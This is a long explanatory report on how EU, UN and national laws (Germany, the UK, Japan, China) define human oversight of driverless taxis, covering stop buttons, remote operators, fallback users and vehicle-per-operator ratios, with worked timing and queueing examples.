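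Paragraph 5 is much stricter. It applies to remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces. The deployer (the organisation using the system) may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This is per-decision review in the form of approval.

Lawmakers therefore knew how to require approval of individual decisions, but in Article 14 they did so only for biometric identification. They probably chose it because a false match can do harm, and the article does not mention timing. The rule is workable because two people can compare the photographs before anyone acts on a match, though the person might leave the building in the meantime. The second check is not required in police, migration, border and asylum work where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

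This rule works only when there is time to wait for people to decide, and a driverless taxi turning left doesn't have that time. The gap in the oncoming traffic lasted four seconds, and a single remote reviewer would have used 1.3 of them. Two people deciding separately could work at the same time, but the taxi would have to wait for the slower one.

### Who could oversee a driverless taxi?

If the Commission copied paragraph 4 into vehicle law unchanged, the duty to make oversight possible would fall on the provider, which develops the system. The deployer would be the taxi company, which might also be the provider. Someone would have to oversee the system, and that could be the passenger, a remote assistant or a fleet manager.

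**Understanding and monitoring (point a).** The overseer must properly understand what the system can and cannot do, and be able to monitor it for anomalies. This practically rules out the passenger, who may never have been in a driverless car. A trained remote assistant understands the system better but usually sees a car only when it sends a request for help. A manager can monitor patterns across the fleet, such as a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights, which now alerts Waymo's staff. That should count as monitoring unless the law requires someone to watch every car continuously.

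Under point (b), the overseer must stay aware of **automation bias**, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. This awareness matters most when a person approves a plan the car proposes, as Motional's assistants do. It would have helped less in the Austin school bus case, where the car was right and the assistant was wrong.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. In a taxi company's operations centre, that context includes long shifts, queues and targets for answering quickly. An on-screen warning about automation bias would do little to help an assistant who has 20 seconds to answer and more cars waiting.

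**Interpreting the output (point c).** Most of an ADS's output is movement, which is easy to see but often hard to explain, especially with an end-to-end system. Remote assistants also have to interpret the car's questions. The Austin case suggests that clearly worded questions may help them more than a better explanation of the driving software.

**Overriding (point d).** The overseer must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Each candidate can do some of this:

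| Person | What they could override | What they could not |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | The decision to take the ride or to continue it | The choice of a gap in traffic |
| Remote assistant | A proposed plan while the car is stopped or moving very slowly | Emergency braking |
| Fleet manager | Where, when and whether the cars operate | Any single manoeuvre in progress |

Nobody in the table can override the car's response to a pedestrian 25 metres ahead. They also can't reverse a turn after the taxi has made it, whereas a bank can reverse a loan refusal the next day. If "any particular situation" included every manoeuvre, no driverless taxi could comply. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" allow a narrower reading, in which people need only be able to override decisions that leave them enough time.

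**Stopping (point e).** The overseer must be able to intervene or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar control that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The passenger could reasonably have this power, unlike the power to override. But stopping a car at once is sometimes more dangerous than letting it continue.

If the passenger in the left-turn example panics and presses the button two seconds before an oncoming car would reach the crossing point, the taxi stops in that car's lane. The oncoming car is 30 metres away, travelling at 54 km/h. If its driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², the car hits the taxi at about 14 km/h. If the taxi had completed the turn, there would have been no collision.

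The button therefore has to request a stop, and the ADS has to choose where and how to make it. Even on a clear road, stopping gently from 50 km/h at 2 m/s² takes about seven seconds and 48 metres. On a motorway or near a level crossing, reaching a safe place may take much longer. This seems compatible with point (e), which requires a halt in a safe state but doesn't require it to be instant. The person decides that the taxi should stop, and the ADS makes all the driving decisions needed to stop it.

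A manager who can stop the whole fleet needs to be even more careful. In the San Francisco blackout, stopping every Waymo car where it stood would have blocked more junctions. Parking the cars or returning them to depots, as Waymo tried to do, is slower but closer to a safe state under Article 14.

### Can anyone test whether the oversight works?

An authority enforcing these duties would need a way to tell effective oversight from oversight that exists only on paper. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches. An auditor can use a checklist, which might ask whether the overseer has had adequate training and whether there is a stop button. Or researchers can run an experiment in which overseers monitor a system for a set time, and measure how often they notice errors and intervene correctly.

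Checklists take little effort, but an organisation can pass one without reducing any risk. Before the Tempe crash, an auditor could have ticked off Uber's driver training, phone rules and manual controls, even though nobody was checking whether the driver watched the road.

Experiments measure what matters, but they need specialist staff and their results may not transfer to other settings. Langer and colleagues also point out that it is unclear how often to repeat them, for example after a software update or a change of personnel. They suggest combining the approaches, using an experiment when a checklist doesn't give a clear answer. Their position paper doesn't test either method.

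For driverless taxis, the difficulty of the experiment depends on the overseer's job. Remote assistants answer many short questions, so a company could mix recorded scenes with known answers into their work. It would need about 3,000 correct answers in a row to show with 95% confidence that assistants get fewer than one answer in a thousand wrong, which would take about 17 hours at 20 seconds per answer. The scenes would have to include rare, dangerous cases such as school buses, and some of the testing should happen while a queue is building up.

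It is much harder to test a person who watches the road for a failure that happens once in 30,000 kilometres. Waiting for real failures would take far too long, and if researchers stage them every half hour, the person learns to expect them and pays more attention than an ordinary driver would. A single test for Article 14 could not cover both automated vehicles and hiring software. Langer and colleagues recognise that people overseeing automated vehicles may need "sustained vigilance over long periods", whereas overseers of hiring software may need training in ethical reasoning.

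Without testable standards, almost any oversight arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could justify its choice afterwards as the best one possible. European and international bodies were still developing such standards when Langer and colleagues wrote. Approval authorities would face the same problem if the Commission transferred Article 14 to vehicle law before anyone had settled how to test compliance.

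### Does data protection law reach a driving manoeuvre?

Data protection law still applies to cars that are exempt from Article 14 of the AI Act, because the amended Article 2(7) generally leaves the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) unaffected. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them.

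Article 22 of the GDPR probably doesn't apply to ordinary manoeuvres. The GDPR's own examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement, in which software assesses a particular person. An ADS decides how the car should move, usually without using any information about who a pedestrian is. Article 22 could arguably still cover driving, because a car's cameras may record an identifiable pedestrian, its software decides without human involvement whether to brake, and few decisions could affect the pedestrian more.

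Even if Article 22 of the GDPR applied to driving decisions, it would be a poor basis for having a person approve each one. Where the GDPR permits solely automated decisions on the basis of a contract or consent, the person affected can ask for human intervention and contest the result, but a pedestrian can't do that before the car brakes. Article 22 is more likely to matter when a taxi company's software automatically closes a customer's account, a decision an employee could review before it took effect.

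## What human role do UN and EU vehicle approval rules require?

The AI Act leaves cars to vehicle law, so the human role in driving depends mostly on that law. Its oldest parts are road traffic treaties written when every vehicle had a driver.

### Does every vehicle need a driver?

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty that applies in most of Europe and many other countries, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. The driver must be able to control the vehicle at all times and be ready to perform any necessary manoeuvre. Taken literally, these rules ban driverless taxis. They also make it doubtful whether a fallback user may watch a film, because someone who needs ten seconds to take over is not in control at all times.

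The treaty's members have relaxed these rules twice. A 2016 amendment accepted driver-assistance systems that met UN vehicle regulations or that the driver could override or switch off, but the vehicle still needed a driver. Article 34bis, in force since July 2022, treats the driver requirement as met while an automated driving system (ADS) is driving, if the ADS complies with national technical regulations, any international ones that apply, and national legislation on how such vehicles may operate.

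Article 34bis applies only in countries that have these rules. If a driverless taxi crossed into a neighbouring country without them, it would no longer meet the Convention's requirement for a driver. The article also doesn't require anyone to supervise the ADS or name a substitute for the driver. Drivers have other duties under the Convention, such as helping injured people after a crash, and each country has to work out who performs them when the car is empty.

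The United States and Japan belong to an older treaty, the 1949 Geneva Convention, which also requires a driver but has no equivalent of Article 34bis. A UN expert group has been drafting a separate convention on the use of automated vehicles in traffic since the early 2020s, and the text was still a draft in 2025. A convention binds only the countries that ratify it, so even a finished text would leave much to national law for years.

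### An operator who may not drive

A 2022 European Commission regulation sets the EU's technical rules for driverless vehicles. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area (such as robotaxis), vehicles that travel a fixed route between two hubs, and cars that park themselves. The regulation doesn't require a driver while the automated driving system is driving, and its recitals exclude these vehicles from the EU's rules on monitoring whether a driver is available.

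It does define two human roles, the "on-board operator" and the "remote intervention operator", but each exists only "where applicable to the ADS safety concept". The manufacturer's design therefore determines whether anyone has the job. If a manufacturer does include an operator, that person may do the following:

| What the operator may do | When |
|---|---|
| Activate, restart or deactivate the ADS | No general limit, but a car with a driver's seat may switch between manual and automated driving only when stationary |
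| Ask the ADS to begin a stopping manoeuvre | At any time |
| Confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes | Only while the vehicle is stationary |
| Ask the ADS to move the vehicle to a better place nearby, at up to 6 km/h | After a stopping manoeuvre, starting from a standstill |
| Choose or change the route or stopping points | At any time |
| Help passengers | In situations identified in advance |

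A remote operator has the same powers, if they can be used safely from a distance. Neither operator may drive, and the ADS must continue to perform the whole dynamic driving task. In the United States, Tesla lets staff drive a stuck car at up to 16 km/h, which would not fit this role. Waymo's tool for prompting a car forward at 3 km/h is slow enough, but it holds the steering at a fixed angle, so an authority would have to decide whether the ADS was still doing all the driving.

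Confirmation is the only item in the list that lets a person review an individual decision, and the regulation allows it only when the vehicle is stationary. If a remote operator confirms a left turn while the taxi is stopped at the junction, the taxi is allowed to turn but not obliged to. The ADS still chooses the gap in traffic, because that is part of the dynamic driving task, and it makes every other decision that can't wait for the operator.

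Some existing practice would need to change because the European definition covers only stationary cars. Motional's assistants, for example, also approve plans while a car is moving very slowly. Requiring the car to be stationary doesn't remove all time pressure, because a waiting car can still block an ambulance.

The operator can still ask a moving vehicle to stop, but the ADS carries out the stop. This resembles the stop button in Article 14 of the AI Act, although the Commission wrote the vehicle rule two years before the Act became law.

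A "dual mode" car has a driver's seat, but the rule on switching modes allows a person to take over only after the car has stopped. Under UN Regulation 157, by contrast, the fallback user of an automated lane keeping system might have to stop watching a film and start driving at 130 km/h.

Manufacturers must tell the approval authority what triggers a request to an operator, how operators interact with the vehicle, and how the design prevents unauthorised interventions, so the authority can examine the operator's role before any vehicle goes on sale. But the EU regulation lets member states set their own rules for the vehicles' use on the road and their safe operation in transport services. A robotaxi could obtain European approval without an operator and still need one under national law.

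### From milliseconds to "micro-changes"

The 2022 regulation originally distinguished operational from tactical functions by speed, with operational functions taking milliseconds and tactical functions taking seconds. These definitions came close to writing into law the argument that driving decisions happen too fast for a person to review each one.

In March 2026 the European Commission replaced the definitions of operational and tactical functions. An operational function is now a capability to control the vehicle's motion in real time through "micro-changes in steering, braking, and accelerating" and immediate actions to avoid crashes. A tactical function is now a capability to perceive the surroundings and to plan, decide on and execute manoeuvres. The Commission said it made the changes to align the definitions with the UN's work and to extend the rules beyond dual-mode vehicles.

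The new wording describes the driving task better but makes tactical and operational functions harder to tell apart. For example, executing a lane change is tactical, while the small steering movements within it are operational. This has limited effect on human oversight because the amendment did not change the two operator definitions. Whether a person may confirm a manoeuvre still depends on whether the vehicle is stationary, which is much easier to check than whether a function is tactical.

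The amendment also lifted a limit on vehicle registrations, but only for automated valet parking. Driverless vehicles rely on exemptions that allow at most 1,500 registrations per vehicle type in the EU each year. In 2022 the Commission planned to write the requirements for unlimited production by July 2024. Robotaxis are still subject to the limit, which is about a third of the number of cars Waymo had in October 2026.

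The new rules for parking require people in some roles, but not to review manoeuvres. The operating manual must define every role needed for safe operation and designate the people responsible. The manufacturer remains solely responsible for meeting the requirements, even if another company runs the system in its car park. The parking system must avoid all collisions with people or objects that cross its path in the direction of travel, so the vehicle will often have to drive well below the 30 km/h limit among parked cars.

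### Two UN rules with different legal force

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes international vehicle standards, adopted two sets of rules for automated driving, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. They share most of their technical content but belong to different treaties. Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, explains how the treaties differ.

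| | UN Regulation 185 | Global Technical Regulation 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Parties include | The EU, Japan and South Korea | The United States, China and Canada |
| How it takes effect | An authority approves a vehicle type, and other countries applying the regulation recognise the approval | Each country decides whether and how to put it into national law |
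| Position in early December 2026 | Not yet in force | Established, but binding on manufacturers only where national law adopts it |

Regulation 185 will take effect around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives them six months to do so. In June, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had reported that the rules would enter into force in about a month, which was wrong for Regulation 185.

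The vote was enough to establish the global regulation, but countries have to act before it affects vehicles on the road. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each member is expected to start the process of adopting all or part of the regulation. A member that concludes it can't do so must give its reasons in writing. China had already told a UN working party in January that its national regulation would build on the draft and add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

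The new regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. The World Forum also amended about 90 older regulations so they can apply to vehicles with an ADS, including those without conventional driver controls. Nobody inside a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals could take over the driving, however attentive they were.

Approval under Regulation 185 would cover only the technical half of Article 34bis, and a country also needs legislation on operating the vehicles. For example, Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, expects the UN rules to inform technical approval in Britain, while a national statute governs authorisation and licensing.

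### A careful human driver as the yardstick

Both UN rules require an ADS to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". This driver is a hypothetical benchmark and has no role in supervising the vehicle. Manufacturers must show that the ADS meets this standard through a safety case and, after approval, by monitoring vehicles in service.

The EU's 2022 regulation instead treats a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Actual drivers include some who are drunk, tired or reading their phones, so matching their overall record should be easier than matching a hypothetical competent and careful driver. How much easier depends on how good a manufacturer assumes that hypothetical driver to be.

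The model driver in UN Regulation 157 has a total reaction time of 1.15 seconds, so it would hit the pedestrian in the 50 km/h example at about 29 km/h. An ADS that reacted in 0.3 seconds would stop in time. If a manufacturer used only this model as its benchmark, its ADS could react much more slowly than current technology can and still match the model driver. Real drivers in near-crashes also tended to brake earlier than the model, so a "careful" driver might already have slowed down.

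The UN's draft guidance leaves open which model of a human driver to use for comparison. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal that calls the human driver a general, technology-neutral comparator. Under the proposal, manufacturers should explain how they apply it and allow for differences between countries. They may combine several methods, none of which is presumed to be better than another. This flexibility suits a standard that has to cover both a motorway lorry and a city taxi, but it means that two authorities could accept comparisons with quite different hypothetical drivers. The working group planned to have the guidance ready for adoption in March 2027, after Regulation 185 is due to take effect.

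### With a fallback user, or without

*The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, describes the two kinds of automated driving feature in the UN rules. ADSF-1 features, which correspond roughly to Level 3, need a fallback user who can resume driving when asked, while ADSF-2 features, roughly Levels 4 and 5, don't.

With an ADSF-1 feature, the ADS must check that the fallback user is ready before it hands over control. If nobody is available or responds, it must bring the vehicle to a mitigated risk condition. An ADSF-2 feature does not require anyone in the vehicle to drive, but if the vehicle has a steering wheel, the rules must also cover the possibility that someone wants to take over.

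The regulation's term for being ready is "suitably engaged", and the test depends partly on where the user has been looking. An April proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would have explained the relevant area as a set of zones: the windscreen, the side windows, the three mirrors and the instrument display. Depending on the feature and the situation, looking at just one of these zones could be enough. However, a user who looks only at the instrument display can check the car's speed without seeing that a lorry is braking ahead.

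In late September, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed a fuller test of whether the user is ready to take over. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the user's gaze could cover several relevant areas instead of one. The user would also have to be physically positioned to operate the controls and have responded appropriately to the handover. The position requirement would replace the requirement to touch the steering wheel, which fits the simulator evidence that a hand on the wheel is a poor sign of readiness.

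The same group also proposed changes to the handover itself:

- An early notice telling the user to get ready would not count as the start of the handover, so a manufacturer could warn people sooner without starting the clock.
- Once the handover began, the vehicle would suspend any films or games that it provided only because the ADS was driving. Music could continue.
- The vehicle would signal with light and with either sound or vibration, and the signals would grow stronger if the user didn't re-engage in the expected time.
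- The ADS would give up control gradually as the user took over, and could take some back if the vehicle began to respond unsafely.
- If time ran out before an ADSF-1 user was suitably engaged, the ADS would stop the vehicle instead of leaving an unprepared person to drive it.

These proposals address weaknesses in human performance. The gradual transfer in particular could protect people who have taken the wheel but don't yet understand the traffic.

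The proposals would also make a user's power to intervene depend on the ADS's assessment of that user. For an ADSF-2 feature, the ADS would begin a handover only if it determined that the user was available to drive. The proposing countries wanted to rule out reading the text as requiring the ADS to start a handover whenever a user asked for one. This restriction is sensible when a passenger has just woken up. But if the ADS has failed to detect a pedestrian and a passenger who has seen her grabs the wheel, the ADS might classify the sudden steering as unsafe, using the same sensors that missed the pedestrian, and take control back. A handover rule has to protect people from both user mistakes and ADS errors, and the ADS can't always distinguish between them.

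### What may remote staff do?

Regulation 185 mentions "remote" 19 times, according to a proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, but defines only remote termination, the disabling of an ADS feature from a distance. The proposal was for the UN working party to define the types of remote support and state which ones the regulation covers.

The drafters had failed to agree on definitions. To limit the confusion, a July proposal for the guidance explained that "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" were meant to have the same meaning. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, both refer to cases when the automated driving system (ADS) needs support with tactical functions while still performing the entire dynamic driving task.

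Under this explanation, remote staff do not count as drivers, but it is hard to apply. Tactical functions are part of the dynamic driving task, so an ADS that needs help with one is arguably not performing the entire task alone. In the Austin school bus case, the ADS steered, braked and watched the road throughout, but the decision to pass depended on the assistant. The EU's 2022 regulation avoids some of this difficulty by listing what an operator may do and when the vehicle must be stationary.

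Without definitions, two authorities could disagree about whether the same remote service's staff were assisting or driving. Countries that apply Regulation 185 recognise each other's approvals, so a lenient interpretation by one authority could affect roads in many other countries.

In an October paper, the United Kingdom proposed that countries first agree on the four categories (termination, fleet management, assistance and driving) and then settle the definitions. The definitions would go into a supplement with no new requirements. Only after that might the group write new rules, including one on how an ADS must perform when it doesn't receive the expected remote support.

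That rule could address the delays at dark junctions in the San Francisco blackout by requiring a car, for example, to clear a junction before it stops to wait, or to proceed cautiously after a set time. An authority could test either behaviour by cutting the car's connection, without deciding how many assistants a fleet needs.

A new UN working group will take up this work, starting with a meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. Its topics include remote assistance, connectivity, how fallback users resume control, and how an automated driving system should respond to emergency vehicles and people directing traffic. The group decides by consensus and has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals. Authorities could therefore be approving vehicles under Regulation 185 for two years or more before the regulation defines remote assistance.

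## Whom do Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan and China require to supervise driverless vehicles?

Until the UN defines remote assistance, each country must decide who has to be available when a driverless vehicle needs help. Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan and China all require someone to be available, but none requires that person to approve ordinary driving decisions. They differ on whether the responsible party must be an individual or can be a company, and on what that party has to do.

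| | Germany | United Kingdom | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for supervision | A qualified individual | A licensed operator, which can be a company | A permit holder, which must appoint an individual supervisor | Remote safety operators working for the taxi company |
| Main duty | Release manoeuvres the vehicle proposes, and deactivate it if necessary | Oversee the vehicle, with details left to regulations | Check the monitoring equipment and respond to accidents | Monitor the vehicles and handle emergencies |
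| How quickly | "Without undue delay", with no number of seconds | Left to regulations | Immediately, if the monitoring equipment fails | No national limit in seconds |
| Vehicles per person | No fixed number | No number in the Act | No number in the Act | Three under 2023 guidelines, but companies report more |
| Who answers for a failure | The vehicle's keeper, and the supervisor if at fault | One company for the driving, the operator for the oversight | The permit holder | In Shenzhen, the vehicle's owner or manager |

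### A broken-down lorry in Germany

Germany's Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), has allowed driverless vehicles since 2021 in operating areas that an authority has approved. Each vehicle must have a "technical supervision", a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The role is closer to per-decision review than to supervision, because this person doesn't have to watch the vehicle but must approve some of its actions beforehand.

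Suppose a driverless taxi comes up behind a broken-down lorry on a two-lane road and can pass only by crossing a solid centre line, which traffic law forbids. When the ADS can continue only by breaking traffic law, the Act requires it to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, so the taxi stops in the safest place it can and switches on its hazard lights. It then sends the supervisor a proposed way past the lorry and the data needed to judge it.

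The supervisor must release the manoeuvre as soon as the taxi displays it, provided that the data allow a proper assessment and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. If the picture is frozen, the supervisor must therefore refuse. The taxi waits until it receives the release. The ADS then drives around the lorry by itself, choosing when to go and braking if someone appears.

The supervisor can also specify a manoeuvre when the ADS can't handle a situation for some other reason. The ADS must check the instruction and reject it if it would endanger anyone. In the Austin school bus case, such a check would have helped only if the ADS had predicted a danger to the children, which is a different task from recognising that passing the bus was illegal.

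The government's reasons for the 2021 law, published by the Bundestag, give more examples, such as a traffic light stuck on red or a stopped car that needs to drive slowly to the next lay-by so that its passengers can get out. The government expected the vehicle to be stationary already in such cases. It excluded problems that arise suddenly and need a quick solution, such as a pedestrian 25 metres ahead. The vehicle must handle these alone everywhere in its operating area.

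German law therefore requires approval mainly when the car can wait for it. The German Act requires the vehicle to request approval "with sufficient time reserve" but doesn't specify how many seconds that is. The European Commission's 2022 regulation is more explicit and requires the vehicle to be stationary.

The supervisor's decision is often a legal one. According to the government, the supervisor may have to accept a manoeuvre that breaks a general traffic rule but is permissible in the situation, such as using the oncoming lane to pass a crashed car. It makes sense to leave this decision to a person because it depends more on judgment than on fast reactions.

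### Why doesn't the German supervisor have to watch?

The Act requires the vehicle to be able to drive without constant monitoring by the supervisor. The government calls the supervisor's job an "Evidenzkontrolle", roughly a check for obvious problems. The vehicle must alert the supervisor when it needs a release or should be deactivated, and the supervisor must be ready to respond at any time. The supervisor also assesses the vehicle's reports on its condition and must contact the passengers without undue delay if the vehicle enters a minimal risk condition.

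The supervisor doesn't have to stay alert for hours while nothing happens, but has to rely on the car to detect its own problems. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian sends no alert. The supervisor and the passengers can deactivate the ADS at any time, but a supervisor who isn't watching has no reason to. Deactivation also doesn't stop the car instantly, because the ADS still has to bring it to a minimal risk condition.

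The government required a supervisor partly because of the Vienna Convention. Article 34bis was not yet in force in 2021, so the government relied on a 2018 UN resolution, which it read as allowing driverless vehicles if a person inside or outside the vehicle could deactivate them. The power to deactivate therefore helped satisfy a treaty written for human drivers. The government did not present it as a way for a remote person to prevent imminent collisions.

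German law is stricter about prototypes. A technical supervisor must be on site and monitor a driverless test vehicle constantly, and someone there must be able to override the system. As the Tempe crash showed, a person who is present may still not be watching.

### An engineer and several helpers

Germany's implementing ordinance, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), requires technical supervisors to have a degree or a state technician's certificate in a field such as vehicle or electrical engineering. They must also complete the manufacturer's training, hold a driving licence for the class of vehicle they supervise, and have no more than three penalty points.

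The supervisor may delegate the work if the vehicle's keeper agrees. The keeper is the person or company that runs the vehicle, which for a taxi would usually be the taxi company. Helpers need at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade, and a driving licence if they release manoeuvres. The manufacturer must train them at least once a year, and the training must end with a practical test that includes simulated malfunctions. This test comes closer than a checklist to measuring whether oversight works. Because the work can be delegated, the person who releases a manoeuvre may not be the engineer whose qualifications the authority checked.

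The German government insisted on a natural person because it feared that an institution's internal organisation could interfere with the supervisor's duties. A practical argument for letting a company take on the role is that nobody can be on duty day and night, and an engineer with many assistants is already more like a manager. Naming an individual, however, lets the authorities know whose training and record to examine. Germany could keep this advantage by licensing a company and requiring it to name the person in charge of each shift.

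German law sets no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor. The government accepted that one person could supervise several, as long as they could still perform their duties for each one. To get an operating area approved, the keeper must prove that someone can release manoeuvres and deactivate the vehicle there at all times. The authority must withdraw the approval if this is no longer guaranteed.

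Some of the duties take long enough to limit how many vehicles one person can supervise in practice. Before ending a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must investigate and document what caused it and whether it was necessary. For the taxi behind the lorry, a short note might be enough. If the cause was a defect, a person has to drive the vehicle manually until it is fixed. The ordinance allows remote control for this only at walking pace and from no more than six metres away, so somebody has to travel to the car. If a stopped vehicle endangers traffic, it must be removed immediately, and the investigation can wait.

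Germany regulates remote driving under a separate ordinance, the *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung* of July 2025, which took effect that December for a five-year trial. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste), describes the ordinance as allowing a person to take control of a vehicle remotely. By contrast, a technical supervisor who approves a manoeuvre leaves the steering to the ADS.

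The record-keeping rules may be the most useful part of the German system. The keeper must record when and how often supervisors release manoeuvres, along with network latency and every command sent to the vehicle. The Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA), which approves vehicles in Germany, can demand any of these data needed for its work. The government wanted the number of releases recorded because a cluster of them could reveal a problem with the vehicle's performance. If they operated in Germany, the seven American companies that refused to tell Senator Markey how often their staff intervene would have to give the KBA such records on demand, although the public might still not see them.

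The KBA told the research service in April 2026 that no vehicle in Germany had an operating permit equivalent to Level 4. Companies were running trials in many German cities, but under the stricter monitoring rule. We therefore don't know how well the technical supervisor works when nobody has to watch the vehicle.

### Who is responsible in Britain?

British requirements depend instead on whether the vehicle needs a person inside who could drive. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines a "user-in-charge" as someone in the vehicle who is in a position to control it but is not doing so while the automated feature drives. This is roughly the fallback user of a Level 3 car. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, each vehicle's authorisation must specify whether a feature works with or without a user-in-charge.

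The user-in-charge is generally immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives. If the car runs a red light while its user is reading, for example, the user has not committed the offence. Each vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity" that is responsible for the driving, as SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains. This entity could be the manufacturer.

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the immunity can continue for a while after the person takes over. It can cover an offence that results from the period of automated driving, unless the person's own driving afterwards fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver and also contributed to the offence. This sensibly protects someone who takes the wheel just as the car is about to hit something, and it is consistent with simulator evidence that drivers need time to recover after automation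 switches off.

The immunity doesn't cover the driver's condition or qualifications, so being drunk or unlicensed can still be an offence. A user may also lose the protection, for example, after a transition demand (the car's request to take over), according to Taylor Wessing's *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act*. A person who ignores the demand can't assume that the company will remain responsible.

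In Germany, a person who activates a Level 3 system legally remains the driver, even though they may turn their attention away from the road. They must take over without undue delay when the system issues a takeover request, and also when obvious circumstances show that the conditions for using it no longer apply. The second duty is difficult for someone watching a film, because they have to notice a problem that the car hasn't reported. British law gives the user clearer protection for what the car does before a takeover request.

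In the United Kingdom, a vehicle without a user-in-charge must have a licensed operator to oversee it. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes it an offence to use a vehicle "without driver or licensed oversight". Taylor Wessing expects that the operator will typically be the manufacturer, so one company could answer for both the driving and the oversight. This would avoid arguments about whether the software or the remote service caused a failure, but the company would be overseeing its own product.

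The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* leaves much of the operator's job to be defined in later regulations. These can require an operator to comply with the conditions in its licence and can give functions to the traffic commissioners, who already license lorry and bus operators. A commissioner might therefore be able to set a staffing level for one robotaxi fleet without imposing it on every company. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act* calls the Act "light on detail" and says it will need multiple regulations.

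In June 2025 the British government announced that small commercial pilots without a safety driver could begin in spring 2026, and that it would implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. The pilots use a separate permit scheme for passenger services, so on that timetable companies can carry passengers in driverless vehicles before the full system of licensed operators exists. Until then, any requirements for remote staff have to be set in the permits.

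### A supervisor for accidents in Japan

Japan's Road Traffic Act has allowed "specified automated operation", which is Level 4 driving without a driver, since April 2023. A company needs a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the local police. The application includes a plan for where and how the vehicles will run. The commission must consult the local mayor before granting the permit.

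In Japan, the permit holder must appoint a "specified automated operation supervisor", who can be in the vehicle or monitor it remotely. A remote supervisor needs equipment that shows and transmits what is happening in and around the vehicle, and must check that the equipment is working and end the automated operation immediately if it isn't. The supervisor doesn't approve manoeuvres and isn't the vehicle's driver.

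Much of a remote supervisor's job comes after the vehicle has stopped. If there is an accident, the supervisor must alert the emergency services and send someone to the scene, and the permit holder must have staff ready to go. These duties determine who helps an injured person when the car is empty, which the road traffic treaties leave to each country. No ADS can give that help, and a person has minutes, rather than fractions of a second, to do most of these tasks.

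Japan's first permit went to a service in the town of Eiheiji in 2023, where small carts carried passengers along a path at up to 12 km/h. One remote supervisor could cover three carts. That October, a cart touched an unattended bicycle at the side of the path. Nobody was hurt, but the service stopped for several months. Investigators found that the cart had failed to recognise a bicycle without a rider. A supervisor could have prevented the contact only by watching that cart at the right moment and realising that it had not recognised the bicycle, and having a named supervisor for only three slow carts did not make such an intervention reliable.

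### How many cars per person in China?

China has come closest to setting a national limit on the number of vehicles per remote operator. The AV Market Strategist, a newsletter quoted by Human Progress, writes that Chinese regulators "long mandated" about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles. At the national level, this ratio comes from trial guidelines that the Ministry of Transport published in December 2023. They allow fully automated taxis to use remote safety operators in designated areas if the city government agrees, with at least one operator for every three vehicles. Other automated taxis need a driver or safety operator on board.

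"Long" is therefore an exaggeration, at least for the national rule. According to the newsletter, the requirement has since loosened. The robotaxi company Pony.ai reported one operator for every 20 vehicles in early 2025 and was aiming for one for every 30 by the end of that year. These are the company's own figures, and it isn't clear whether the ministry changed its guidelines or cities allowed more vehicles per operator. A city's permission matters more to a taxi company's daily operations, but without a published national change, the current limit is hard to determine.

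The newsletter attributes the original ratio to safety concerns and to fears that millions of taxi drivers could lose their jobs. If employment was part of the reason, three can't be read as an estimate of how many cars one person can supervise safely. A company's success in reaching 20 doesn't prove that 20 is safe either, because the company also saves money by employing fewer people.

To see how much the stricter ratio helps, suppose a company has 300 taxis, and each needs help for two minutes once every two hours. The Erlang C formula gives the share of requests that wait in normal service. The last column assumes that all 300 taxis stop and request help at once.

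| Taxis per operator | Operators on duty | Requests that wait on a normal day | Longest wait if every taxi stops at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | Almost none | 4 minutes |
| 20 | 15 | Fewer than 0.1% | 38 minutes |
| 30 | 10 | About 4% | 58 minutes |

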